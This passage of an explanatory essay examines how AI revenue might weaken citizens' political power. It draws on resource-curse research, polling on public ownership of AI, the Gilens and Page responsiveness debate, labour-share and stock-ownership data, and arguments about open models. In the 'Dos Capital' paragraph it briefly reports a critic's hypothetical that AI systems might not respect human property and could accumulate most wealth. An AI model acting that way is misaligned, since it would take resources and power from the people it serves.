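Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters see public services but not theft, so a bigger budget makes the same theft harder to notice. Suppose a mayor of average ability has a budget of 100 and voters expect him to steal 10, leaving 90 for services. If he steals another 5, services fall to 85, and voters conclude he is about 6% less competent than they thought. With a budget of 200 and the same expected theft, another 5 cuts services from 190 to 185, and he looks less than 3% worse. In line with the model, voters punished exposed corruption less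 in towns just above the thresholds.

This shows that extra money from outside can worsen government, but extra tax revenue might do the same. In the model, the source of the money makes no difference, because a mayor can hide theft in a large budget whoever paid for it. Testing whether taxpaying matters requires comparing the effects of the two kinds of money.

Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, did this in Colombia, where municipalities collect a property tax and some also receive oil royalties. A national institute periodically reassesses property values, one group of towns at a time, and a town's tax revenue jumps when its properties are reassessed. Royalties rise and fall with the world oil price, which Colombia is too small to affect. Neither change depends much on how well a town's mayor is doing the job.

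Extra property tax revenue raised school enrolment and water quality, and made it more likely that all poor residents had subsidised health insurance. An equal increase in royalties had almost no effect on any of these, even though the law required towns to spend royalties on education, health and water until they met set targets. Martínez puts the effects of tax revenue at ten or more times those of royalties. Oil towns also improved their services when their tax revenue rose, so the difference was not simply that they were worse at governing. Royalties had still not improved services after seven years, so the towns did not appear to be saving them for larger projects.

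Extra royalties also made it more likely that a national watchdog would prosecute the mayor and senior staff, find them guilty and remove them from office. Tax revenue seemed to make this less likely, but that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that taxpayers themselves caused the different results is even weaker. Protests about local services became more common when tax revenue rose and less common when royalties rose, but again the difference was not statistically significant. Fear of losing the next election can't be the whole explanation, because Colombian mayors cannot seek re-election after their single four-year term.

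Experiments come closer to measuring what taxpayers do. Martínez cites two, by Laura Paler and Lucy Martin, as evidence that people are more willing to hold a government to account when it taxes them. He suggests that taxpayers may know more about how much money the government has, or may care more about what happens to it. A government could address a lack of knowledge by publishing its oil or AI revenue and sending every household a statement, but this won't help much if people care less about money they never held.

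Outside money is sometimes well spent. Stephan Litschig, cited by Brollo and colleagues, found that larger federal grants in Brazil in the 1980s raised spending on schools and improved literacy. Competent administration may help too. *Avoiding a natural resource curse?* (2023) followed 1,078 Colombian municipalities from 2006 to 2017, through a reform that cut the royalties of oil-producing towns. It found that producing towns made more effort to collect taxes where their administration was more efficient.

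All these towns also belong to a larger state with courts, auditors and national elections. A mayor who steals royalties may have to answer to a national watchdog. A national government funded by AI revenue would have no such authority above it, so the local results could understate the danger.

### Armies

States have also needed citizens to fight, and in the First World War they needed millions. British trade unionists called for the "conscription of wealth" to match the conscription of men. The steep rise in US taxes on top incomes that Winters describes came in the same years. In 1918, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, and to men of 19 who had served in the war.

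It's hard to know how much of this came from soldiers' bargaining power. Wars are expensive, and a government that needs money quickly will tax those who have it. Sweden stayed neutral and still extended the vote just after the war, which Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to fear of revolution. Mass armies can also coexist with dictatorship, as the Soviet Union's did for seventy years.

Britain stopped calling up conscripts in 1960 and the United States in 1973, which provides a partial test of what happens when a democracy stops needing mass armies. Neither country took the vote away from anyone. The top rate of US income tax did fall, from 70% in the 1970s to 28% in 1988, but many other things changed in those years. The test is only partial because both countries still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers.

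In Ross's data, countries that exported more oil spent a larger share of national income on their armed forces but did not have significantly more soldiers relative to their workforce. Ethnic tension did not explain the spending. Oil money may have bought better weapons and pay rather than larger forces, which would let a ruler rely on fewer people. But the evidence that this spending held back democracy is weak. Its estimated effect was only marginally significant, and controlling for it reduced oil's estimated effect on democracy by just 6%.

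### Norway

Norway is a counterexample. In 1995 its fuel exports were worth 13% of GDP, making it the sixteenth most oil-reliant country on Ross's list, yet it remained one of the most democratic countries in the world. The common explanation is that Norway was a firmly established democracy before it had any oil. Its parliament had won control over the government in 1884, and all men had the vote by 1898 and all women by 1913. Drillers didn't find the first large oil field until 1969, so voters, parties and a free press were already in place to argue over the money.

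The finding that oil has no average effect on existing democracies supports this explanation, as do the cases of Britain, Canada and the United States. But all these countries were also rich before their governments took in large oil revenues, or had large economies besides oil. Ross's estimates predict that oil will do little damage in a rich country, whatever its history. Norway's case alone therefore can't show whether its democracy or its wealth protected it.

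Botswana shows that a country can stay democratic while relying on minerals, even if it was neither rich nor a long-established democracy beforehand. It was among the poorest countries in the world when it became independent in 1966, with an elected government, and prospectors found diamonds there the following year. It later topped Ross's list of countries reliant on non-fuel minerals. It has held regular elections throughout, and one party won all of them until 2024, when it lost and handed over power.

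Venezuela was already a major oil producer when it became a democracy in 1958. It nationalised the industry in 1976 and remained democratic for another two decades before its elected leaders dismantled the limits on their own power. Having democracy before the government controls the oil therefore improves a country's chances of staying democratic but doesn't guarantee it.

Martínez cites research by Lars-Erik Borge and colleagues on Norwegian municipalities that earn money from hydroelectric power. Extra hydropower income reduced the efficiency of their spending, but by less than extra revenue from other sources did. This is roughly the reverse of the Colombian result, and it suggests that strong local institutions can make the source of the money matter less.

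Norway's experience is a limited guide to AI, however, because Norwegians kept working after the country found oil. They continued to pay income tax, join unions and do military service, so the government gained a new source of money without losing its need for them. Norway also puts its oil revenue into a public wealth fund, but its citizens would have had plenty of political influence without one.

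### How far AI income resembles oil income

Like oil, AI-driven production could let a few people produce a very large income. It could go much further, because oil replaces only the taxes that citizens pay, while AI could also replace their work. Ross found that rising incomes offset some of oil's harm to democracy, and he tested several reasons why richer countries might be more democratic. Higher employment in industry was associated with more democracy, but education, life expectancy and city living made no significant difference. If jobs are what link income to democracy, an economy that grew richer while employing fewer people might lose the benefit. The test is rough, since it covers only about 75 countries.

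Governments could seize oil in the 1970s because it was fixed in place. AI companies can move profits, staff and models abroad far more easily, although data centres are harder to move once built. Most governments would therefore struggle to take anything close to 98% of the profits. Their position might be closer to that of oil countries in the 1950s, which bargained with a few foreign companies over a modest share.

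Private ownership of AI makes the comparison with oil less direct. Andersen and Ross found little sign that oil harmed democracy while private companies kept most of the profits, and they cite Pauline Jones Luong and Erika Weinthal, who argue that oil does damage only when the government dominates the industry. On that evidence, privately owned AI should be safer for democracy than state-owned AI, and putting AI's profits into the treasury would carry its own risk.

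But this evidence is about how governments use money, while the concentration claim is about how private owners use it. The old oil companies were mostly foreign to the countries where they drilled and had no votes to win there. They could still endanger a government. Britain and the United States helped to overthrow Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh, in 1953 after he nationalised a British company's oil. The owners of AI companies are often citizens of the democracies where they operate, and can fund candidates and lobby openly. Studies of oil revenue are of little use in judging how much influence that would give them.

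The most reassuring difference from oil is that AI income is arising first in rich democracies that already have tax systems, courts and auditors, the conditions in which oil has done least harm. Those conditions could weaken, though, if wages shrank and governments came to depend on taxes from a few AI companies. Most citizens would then see public money as money that somebody else paid, much as residents of Colombia's oil towns see royalties. A government could try to keep them involved by paying everyone a larger dividend and taxing part of it back, but it is unclear whether people would guard that money as closely as money they had earned.

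## What the public wants, and whether policy follows it

Citizens could use their votes to claim a share of AI's profits while employers still need them, and many Americans seem to like the idea. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 69% of people who read about a plan to make AI companies give half their stock to a public fund said they supported it. But polls can overstate how much people want something, and political scientists have argued for twenty years about whether American policy follows ordinary people's opinions at all.

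### Support for public ownership of AI

Verasight, a survey company, asked 1,690 US adults on June 18 and 19 whether they supported or opposed a proposal to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create such a fund the same month. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, read that "a Senator" had made the proposal, and the other half read the same sentence with Sanders's name in it.

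| Sponsor named in the question | Strongly support | Somewhat support | Somewhat oppose | Strongly oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Senator" (849 people) | 21% | 48% | 20% | 12% |
| Bernie Sanders (841 people) | 24% | 40% | 21% | 15% |

The 69% in the headlines comes from the top row, so it is based on 849 people, not 1,690. Support was lower, at 64%, when Sanders was named, though a five-point gap between groups this size could be due to chance. Without Sanders's name, 81% of adults under 30 supported the plan, compared with 62% of those aged 65 and over.

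The question about the stock transfer had no "not sure" option, which probably raised the figure for support a good deal. Verasight offered that option on other questions in the survey. About a third of people chose it when asked why AI companies propose regulations, and 35% chose it when asked who should have the final say on AI safety. If a third had chosen it on the stock transfer question, in equal proportion from supporters and opponents, support would have been about 46% and opposition about 21%. Supporters would still outnumber opponents by about two to one, but they would no longer be a majority of the public.

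The question also gave no arguments against the plan. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, lists several, including that it would violate property rights and discourage investment. The phrase "owned by the American public" may also have raised support. Schena (2026), writing in Fortune, described the same proposal as a "government-run" fund, and some people who like the first description might dislike the second. The question didn't mention who would vote the fund's shares, so the poll measures support for public ownership but not whether people also want control.

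A month before the survey, the political economist Andy Hall reviewed other pollsters' results in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* (2026) and concluded that Americans were anxious about AI but not yet in revolt against it. In a January survey by Blue Rose, AI was rising fast as an issue but had not reached the top 20. When an April Fox News poll asked people to name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1% said AI. Hall reserves the word "backlash" for concrete demands for punitive policies, and had found no bill in Congress or the states that responded to mass job losses with such policies. The Sanders bill arrived within weeks. Its popularity is only weak evidence against Hall's conclusion, because approving of a plan when a pollster describes it is much easier than choosing a candidate because of it.

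Support might also split along party lines once politicians start arguing about the plan. Hall notes that Republicans and Democrats both favour regulating AI when the question is vague, but that Democrats want more economic intervention when it is specific. Party differences in how people experience AI at work are small so far. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, used Gallup data on workers and found that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in early 2026, a gap that was not statistically significant after they controlled for education. The exception is fear of losing a job to AI, on which the parties did not differ measurably through 2025 but differed by 4.2 percentage points by early 2026. Since this fear is one of the main reasons to want a share in AI companies, a wider gap could make public ownership a partisan cause.

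Hall expects a real backlash if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. By recent estimates, the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, so a two-point rise would have been enough to change the result in 2024. Hall admits the threshold is a guess. If it is roughly right, the public would make its strongest demands just as its power to strike was shrinking, and would have to rely mainly on its votes.

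### The Gilens and Page study

The best-known study of whether votes are enough to make policy follow what the public wants is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked whether people favoured a particular policy change. For each change, they estimated support among average citizens (in the middle of the income distribution) and affluent citizens (at the 90th percentile). They also recorded the positions of 43 prominent interest groups and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

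The table gives their main estimates, which Bashir (2015) reprints. A higher number means that support from that group is more strongly associated with a policy being adopted. The estimates in the second column hold the views of the other two groups constant.

| Whose support | Considered alone | Considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
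| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

When Gilens and Page accounted for what affluent citizens and interest groups wanted, they estimated that average citizens had almost no influence on policy. Average citizens appeared to have a lot of influence only when their preferences were considered alone. Gilens and Page concluded that policy matches the views of average citizens mostly because affluent citizens share those views.

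*The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (Gilens 2015) quotes the original article's statement that average citizens often get the policies they want, but more as "coincident beneficiaries" than as the cause. They are like a commuter who gets a lift from a neighbour because both work on the same street, and who will have to walk if the neighbour changes jobs. If Gilens and Page are right, ordinary citizens are vulnerable to anything that gives the affluent different interests from theirs.

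### When average and affluent citizens disagree

Branham, Soroka and Wlezien tested this in *When do the Rich Win?* with the same data, by looking at the policies on which the two groups disagreed. Majorities of both groups were on the same side of 1,594 policies, 89.6% of the total. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53%) and average citizens 87 times (47%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

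That apparent near equality depends partly on who wanted change. Most proposals fail, whoever supports them, so the side that opposes a change usually wins. In these 185 disputes, average citizens were more often the ones opposing change.

| | Adopted | Not adopted | Share adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affluent in favour, average citizens against | 40 | 67 | 37% |
| Average citizens in favour, affluent against | 20 | 58 | 26% |

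Average citizens therefore did well at blocking policy changes but less well at getting them adopted. Branham and colleagues find the difference between 37% and 26% barely statistically significant. The data may somewhat exaggerate this difference because they sometimes include several questions about one decision. Bashir found at least nine questions on the North American Free Trade Agreement, each counted as a separate victory for the affluent.

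The affluent did not always use their influence to protect their wealth. Of the policies adopted over the objections of average citizens, Branham and colleagues classed 15 as conservative and eight as liberal, including wider access to the abortion pill RU-486. They found no sign that the affluent did especially well on economic questions. However, in 22 years, average citizens never got a conservative policy adopted against the wishes of the affluent.

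Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, makes the related objection that the affluent and the middle class tend to rank policies in the same order even when they differ in how much they like them, so policy ends up about where it would if the government represented only the middle class. Gilens replied that the affluent were twice as likely as average citizens to see policies they strongly favoured adopted. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this figure rested on 5.1% of the data, and that giving average citizens the same success rate would have changed only about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004. How much those 20 outcomes matter depends on the policies involved, since one large tax cut can matter more than a hundred minor laws.

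These win rates don't show who caused the outcomes. A group can win half its disputes because politicians listen to it, or because someone more powerful happened to agree with it.

### Whether the data can show who has influence

Affluent and average citizens have such similar opinions that it is hard to separate their effects on policy. Their levels of support have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together.

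Bashir argued that this similarity made Gilens and Page's method unreliable. In simulated data where average citizens had over half as much influence as the affluent, the method estimated their influence at essentially zero in more than 20% of trials. Gilens reran the simulation and traced this result to its design. Bashir had kept only about 5% of the simulated datasets, and in those the influence of average citizens was unusually weak. When Gilens kept them all and corrected another flaw, the method made this mistake in less than 1% of trials. Gilens seems to be right.

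A more serious doubt concerns an adjustment Gilens and Page made to the data. They thought some of the similarity between the groups came from survey errors, such as a badly worded question that pushes everyone's answers in the same direction, so they lowered the correlation from 0.94 to 0.78. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, finds that the results are sensitive to the size of this adjustment. Nobody can know the correct size, and the adjustment they made was probably too large.

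Enns, who works for both Cornell University and Verasight, has also challenged Gilens's other main method, which uses only the policies on which poor and affluent citizens differed by more than ten percentage points. Among those 723 policies, adoption was correlated with support from affluent citizens but not with support from the poor. Enns attributes this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern present in each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined.

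To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that a policy is more likely to pass, for whatever reason, when the affluent like it more than the poor do. Suppose also that 20 points more support from the poor always raises a policy's chance of passing by 10 points.

| Support among the poor | Chance of passing if the affluent like it more | Chance of passing if the poor like it more | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
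| 30% | 40% | no such policies | 40% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 70% | no such policies | 40% | 40% |

In both middle columns, support from the poor helps. In the last column it appears to make no difference, because the policies most popular with the poor also have the worst odds of being adopted. When Enns allowed for this in the real data, the estimated effect of support from the poor rose from 0.02 to 0.33, while that of support from the affluent fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

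Enns concludes that the data cannot show which income group policy follows, so they don't establish that the poor and the affluent have equal influence. Enns simulated a country in which politicians listened only to the affluent, and the corrected method still estimated an effect of 0.31 for the poor, because the two groups' opinions were so similar. When the simulated politicians listened only to the poor, the method wrongly found an effect for the affluent. Enns also finds that a policy's adoption is about as strongly associated with support from the public as a whole as with support from business groups. But the public includes the affluent, so this finding can't show that everyone else influences policy.

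The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"*, asked Enns whether the correction changes much, since policies that the affluent like more than others do still have a better chance of passing. That is close to what most people took the original finding to mean. Enns doubts that this is an advantage for the affluent. In 1986, for example, 17% of them supported a proposed cut to Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, compared with 6% of the poor. This put the cut among the policies with better odds, even though 83% of the affluent didn't support it. Enns suspects that business groups, the very rich or politicians themselves improve the odds of such policies.

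The policies that poor people particularly want are less likely to pass either way, but the cause matters for predicting how AI would affect political influence. If politicians respond mainly to people like the top tenth of earners, influence would stay fairly widely spread, but if they respond to large companies and billionaires, the owners of AI are most likely to gain.

### Other evidence

*Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, a review of the field, notes that Elsässer and colleagues and Schakel reached much the same conclusion about European democracies as Gilens had about America. Those studies covered Germany and the Netherlands, where campaigns cost far less than in America, so donations are unlikely to be the whole explanation. However, Enns lists Schakel's work among studies that, like Gilens's, look only at policies where groups differ, so Simpson's paradox may affect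 it as well. Enns also cites research, including work by Elkjær and Iversen, finding that policy sometimes followed the middle or even the bottom of the income distribution more closely than the top.

Referendums avoid some of the problems with surveys because they record votes on actual proposals. Brunner, Ross and Washington, in a study cited by Enns, compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with the votes of the poorest and richest neighbourhoods on the same proposals. They did not find that poorer areas were less well represented than richer ones.

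This research provides very little evidence about the very rich, although newspapers reported Gilens and Page's study as proof that America is an oligarchy. A family at the 90th percentile had an income of just over $155,000 in 2022, about what two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California, would earn together, as Enns notes. Some political donor networks ask their members to give more than that every year. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they had detected belonged to multimillionaires and billionaires, but their surveys reached too few such people to test this.

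Fundraising is one way the very rich might get more attention. In a comment on Gelman's post, a former candidate who had won a local election wrote that politicians spend a great deal of time asking for money, that it makes sense to ask those who have it, and that the conversation then turns to what the donor cares about. A donor could influence a politician this way without asking for anything improper.

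The very rich could also influence which proposals are put to a vote or included in a survey. Dahl's imaginary committee of property holders never lost a vote because it controlled the agenda, and a study of how often each group won would have missed its power. Pollsters mostly ask about ideas already in public debate. Verasight asked about giving the public half of AI companies' stock only after a senator had proposed it.

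### What could change with AI

In the years that Gilens and Page studied, Americans had possible sources of political influence besides their votes. Employers needed their labour, the government taxed their wages, and many belonged to unions. The data cannot separate the influence of voting from that of work. If most of citizens' influence came from voting, it could largely survive a shift to AI-driven production. Some evidence suggests that organisation mattered too. Bashir cites Gilens's finding that social welfare policy matches the views of low- and middle-income citizens better than other policy does, largely because of mass-membership groups, which include unions. Unions would lose much of their strength if their members could no longer strike effectively.

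AI might also bring the interests of the affluent citizens in these studies closer to those of average citizens. An affluent couple, such as two teachers in Bakersfield, lives on wages just as a middle-income family does, which may be one reason the two groups agree so often. If AI replaced both families' work, they would probably agree even more, and their main opponents would be owners who rarely appear in surveys. A study that compared average citizens with the top tenth of earners could then find almost no difference in influence between them, even if neither group had any.

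The difficulty of passing laws would also start to hurt ordinary citizens. Between 1981 and 2002 it often protected them, because they were more likely than the affluent to prefer the status quo. But AI can move income from workers to owners without a new law, and taking some of it back for the public requires one. Bashir found that even when at least 80% of average citizens supported a change in those years, the government made it only 47% of the time.

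## Who owns AI production, and what open models change

American workers now receive a smaller share of what businesses produce than at any time since records began in 1947. Much of the rest goes to shareholders, and a small group of rich families owns most of the shares. Both patterns began before the AI boom. Some economists expect AI to take them to an extreme, while others expect it to become so cheap and widely available that who owns it matters less.

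### The labour share

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the labour share in the nonfarm business sector, which leaves out farms, government and non-profit organisations. The figures below come from its release *Productivity and Costs* (2026), Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) and, for 1947, ImpactAlpha's *Designing broad-based ownership of AI to share power along with wealth*.

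| Period | Labour share of nonfarm business output |
|---|---|
| 1947 | 65.8% |
| First quarter of 2000 | 63.9% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 53.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52.8% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% |

The share was two points lower in 2000 than in 1947, but it has fallen by eleven points since. The latest quarterly fall, of a tenth of a point, is smaller than some of the Bureau's revisions. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) reported the Bureau's first estimate for early 2026, 54.1%, as a record low. In January, Fortune (2026) had reported a lower figure, 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, so the Bureau must have revised that figure upward in between.

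A second measure gives a similar result. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), and 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. This measure includes government employees but not the earnings of the self-employed.

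In the year to the third quarter, average hourly pay rose by 0.7% after inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4%.

AI does not explain most of the fall in workers' share. Krugman notes in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (2026) that the share was already falling rapidly before the AI boom. GDN Online lists weaker unions and the move of well-paid factory jobs overseas among the causes, and AI only as a possible recent one. If AI were already replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour should be growing unusually fast, but it has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, against an average of 2.2% since 1947. It grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the latest quarter, but one quarter is weak evidence of a trend.

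AI could be lowering the labour share even if it replaces no workers. Krugman argues that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in housing and factories. A data centre uses a huge amount of capital and employs very few people, so the economy needs fewer workers than if the same money had built a factory.

### Who owns the shares

Some of the income that doesn't go to workers only pays to replace worn-out or obsolete equipment, and AI chips lose value quickly. But corporate profits have also grown, from 7% of gross domestic income in 1980 to 12.1%, according to ImpactAlpha.

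The table uses the Federal Reserve's estimates of who owned American companies in the first quarter of 2026. KBEW 98 Country republished the data from The Motley Fool, and they also appear in *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) on FRED, the database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis. The figure for the richest 0.1% is calculated from the $13.3 trillion of stock in FRED's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026).

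| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of corporate stock and mutual funds |
|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | about 24% |
| Rest of the richest 1% | about 26% |
| Next 9% | 37% |
| Next 40% | about 12% |
| Poorest 50% | 1.1% |

If AI raised the value of these holdings by $1 trillion, and the gain were split in proportion to what people already own, households in the poorest half would gain about $165 each on average, and those in the richest 0.1% about $1.8 million.

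Stock ownership is much more concentrated than wealth as a whole, so a rising stock market tends to widen the wealth gap. The richest 1% hold 32.5% of U.S. household wealth and the poorest half hold 2.3% (Beren, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*, 2026). Stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025 (Axios, *Stocks drive record share of American wealth*, 2026). Since 2019, the wealth of the richest 0.1% has more than doubled, while that of the rest of the top 1% has grown by 68% (Osmonbekov, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*, 2026).

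According to the Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* (2026), the stock figures include shares in private corporations, so they cover stakes in unlisted AI companies. But they leave out stock held through workplace pension plans, which spread ownership more widely. In 2022, 58% of American families owned some stock, including through retirement accounts, but only 21% owned shares directly.

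The richest 0.1% hold only 1.6% of the entitlements in traditional pensions (FRED, *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements Held by the Top 0.1%*, 2026). The rest of the top 1% hold 10.6% of the entitlements in individual plans such as 401(k)s (FRED, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements*, 2026), but about 26% of stock, as the table shows.

Counting pensions would make ownership look less concentrated, but a pension is often a weaker claim than a share. A traditional pension pays a promised amount, so a retired teacher's cheque is no larger if her fund bought Nvidia early. Pension fund managers, rather than pension holders, also usually vote the shares.

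### Chips, data centres and models

The supply of AI chips depends on a few companies. Nvidia designs more AI chips than any other company, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

Data centres are too expensive for nearly everyone else. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest one operating, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had 946 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about as much electricity as 800,000 American homes use. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch estimated that one of China's largest sites had about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

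Epoch also estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, if a university bought the same amount of computing power every quarter, its share of new capacity would halve about every nine months.

At the frontier, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on Epoch's index of model capabilities in November 2026. So the leading companies compete, but there are few of them. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for computing power has further concentrated capital and given the technology industry more reason to try to capture its regulators.

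### Why owners might end up with nearly everything

The best-known argument that ownership will decide the long run is *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated more equipment, each piece earned less and workers became more valuable. But this correction disappears if machines can work without people.

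Economists measure how easily firms can swap workers for machines with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If σ is 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use 2% more machines per worker. In a standard model,

capital income ÷ labour income = a constant × (capital per worker)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Accumulating capital lowers its owners' share of income when σ is below 1, because the exponent is then negative, and raises it when σ is above 1. The table starts from a capital share of 40% and holds technology fixed.

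| Capital per worker | Capital share if σ = 0.5 | Capital share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 40% | 40% |
| 2 times as much | 25% | 49% |
| 16 times as much | 4% | 73% |
| 1,000 times as much | under 0.1% | 95% |

Capital's share never collapsed the way the middle column suggests, because new technology kept letting each worker use more equipment. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies as evidence that machines have not been easy substitutes for American workers so far. They expect AI and robots to change that.

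Income would then become about as unequal as the ownership of capital. On the Gini scale, where 1 means one person has everything, Trammell and Patel put American wealth at 0.75 and stock ownership well above 0.9. The highest Gini for income on record in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect stock to matter more than other wealth, because housing makes up about half of what the poorest half of Americans own, and an ordinary house in Kansas City contributes nothing to a robot factory.

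Inequality could then keep growing. If a family with $1 billion earns 10% a year, a family with $100,000 earns 7%, and both reinvest everything, the first family goes from 10,000 times as rich as the second to about 40,000 times as rich after 50 years. Richer investors can already buy into fast-growing companies that are closed to the public, and private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

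### What the argument needs

The argument depends on machines being near-perfect substitutes for people, returns to capital staying high even as capital accumulates, and governments redistributing little.

Trammell and Patel's first condition requires every job's output to have a machine-made alternative close enough that customers don't shift their spending to the human version as machine-made goods become plentiful. This could hold even if some jobs remained. In *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, the first candidate for what stays scarce is relational work, where the customer wants a person. If people with cheap food and free software spent most of their money on human teachers, carers and musicians, the labour share could even rise.

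In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) disputes the second condition. He accepts that AI could raise capital's share to 70% or 80%, but thinks it would probably level off there. People invest only if the return covers depreciation and compensates them for waiting. AI hardware might lose 30% of its value each year as better models come out, so if savers also want 3%, a $100 machine would have to earn $33 a year. For capital to grow without limit, new machines must earn that return however many already exist.

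Obsolescence may be a weaker obstacle than Albrecht suggests, because a machine becomes obsolete when the same money buys something better. Suppose a $100 robot loses 30% of its value each year because an identical new one costs 30% less, and an extra robot always produces at least $20 of output a year. At first, $100 buys one robot, which earns less than the $33 a year needed for the investment to pay. Two years later, $100 buys about two robots, which together earn about $41, so investment pays again. Shortages of land or energy are a better reason to expect a limit, but then much of the income would go to whoever owned the land and energy, not to workers.

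Citizens' political influence may be much the same whether capital receives 75% of income or all of it, because the power of a strike depends on whether machines can replace the strikers.

Redistribution could break the link between ownership and income. Trammell and Patel think it would be easier to justify in an automated economy, because taxes would no longer discourage people from working hard. They propose a global tax on capital that rises with wealth. It would have to be global because investors can put new capital wherever taxes are lowest. If two countries start with equal capital and investors put all their profits into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade if capital earns 5% a year. If capital earns 100% a year, this takes a year.

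Albrecht objects that even a global tax could hurt workers. If savers insist on 5% after tax, a 50% tax means they will fund only projects that earn at least 10%. Companies then build fewer machines, and people who work with those machines earn less. This concern applies as long as most people live on wages, which could be for decades. It would be less serious if wages had become a small part of income, since a modest tax on an enormous economy could support everyone.

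The choice of tax also affects who holds power. Some of the essay's critics prefer to tax consumption, since unspent wealth does not raise its owner's standard of living. Trammell and Patel concede that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally to everyone, would be efficient. But they calculate that capital would still end up completely concentrated, leaving citizens with an income but owning almost nothing. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat taxing autonomous AI systems as a harvesting problem, in which the best rate depends on how much people value the future relative to the present.

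In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi criticizes the essay for assuming that humans will go on owning the capital and that AI systems will respect their property. If AI systems could own assets and invest better than people, they might end up with most of the wealth. This would be bad for today's shareholders too, but it wouldn't give ordinary citizens any more power.

Trammell and Patel also doubt that people who are no longer needed for production must lose political power. They suggest that power can come from the ability to destroy as well as to produce, and that a society could deliberately keep enough of that power spread among many people. It's hard to see how this would work safely. Kulveit, whose objection thezvi endorses, expects people's capacity for useful violence to shrink along with their share of capital.

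### The case for dispersal

Cheap AI could weaken its owners. In an example from Trammell and Patel, the owners of desert wells earn a lot while water is scarce. If they all keep digging, the price falls so far that their combined income drops, and most of the benefit goes to people who use the water. The same could happen to the owners of AI, because AI companies are adding capacity very quickly and customers who find one leading model too expensive can switch to another.

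Open-weight models add to this pressure. The best of them, mostly Chinese, were some months behind the best closed models in December 2026. A company can therefore charge a high price for a closed model only where it outperforms the free ones, and only until they catch up. Any firm with suitable hardware can host an open-weight model, so the hosts have to compete as well. Nobody can take back a downloaded copy, which gives countries and firms some protection against the kind of cut-off Carvalho feared.

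History offers some support. Trammell and Patel note that the developers of a new technology have usually captured only a small part of the gains. For example, most of the gains from railways went to people who bought and sold goods that trains could carry cheaply, not to the railway owners.

Ownership could also spread without any redistribution. Someone who starts a company today often has to sell much of it to investors to pay staff. If AI could do most of the staff's work for a few hundred dollars a month, she could keep the whole company, and thousands of other people could do the same. In politics, a tenants' association could check a developer's 2,000-page planning application in an afternoon, which now takes a team of consultants. If almost everyone could use AI nearly as good as the best, owning an AI company might bring no more political power than owning an electricity company.

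### What access does not provide

Open-weight models are free to download but cost money to run. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes of memory, about 30 times as much as an ordinary laptop has. Most people would have to rent the hardware, often from the large companies that open-weight models were supposed to make them less dependent on.

Cheaper computing also leaves rich users with the same relative advantage. Suppose an AI agent costs $5 an hour to run. A tenants' association with $1,000 can buy 200 hours of work, while a property company with $100 million can buy 20 million. If the price falls by 90%, both can buy ten times as many hours, but the company can still buy 100,000 times as many as the tenants.

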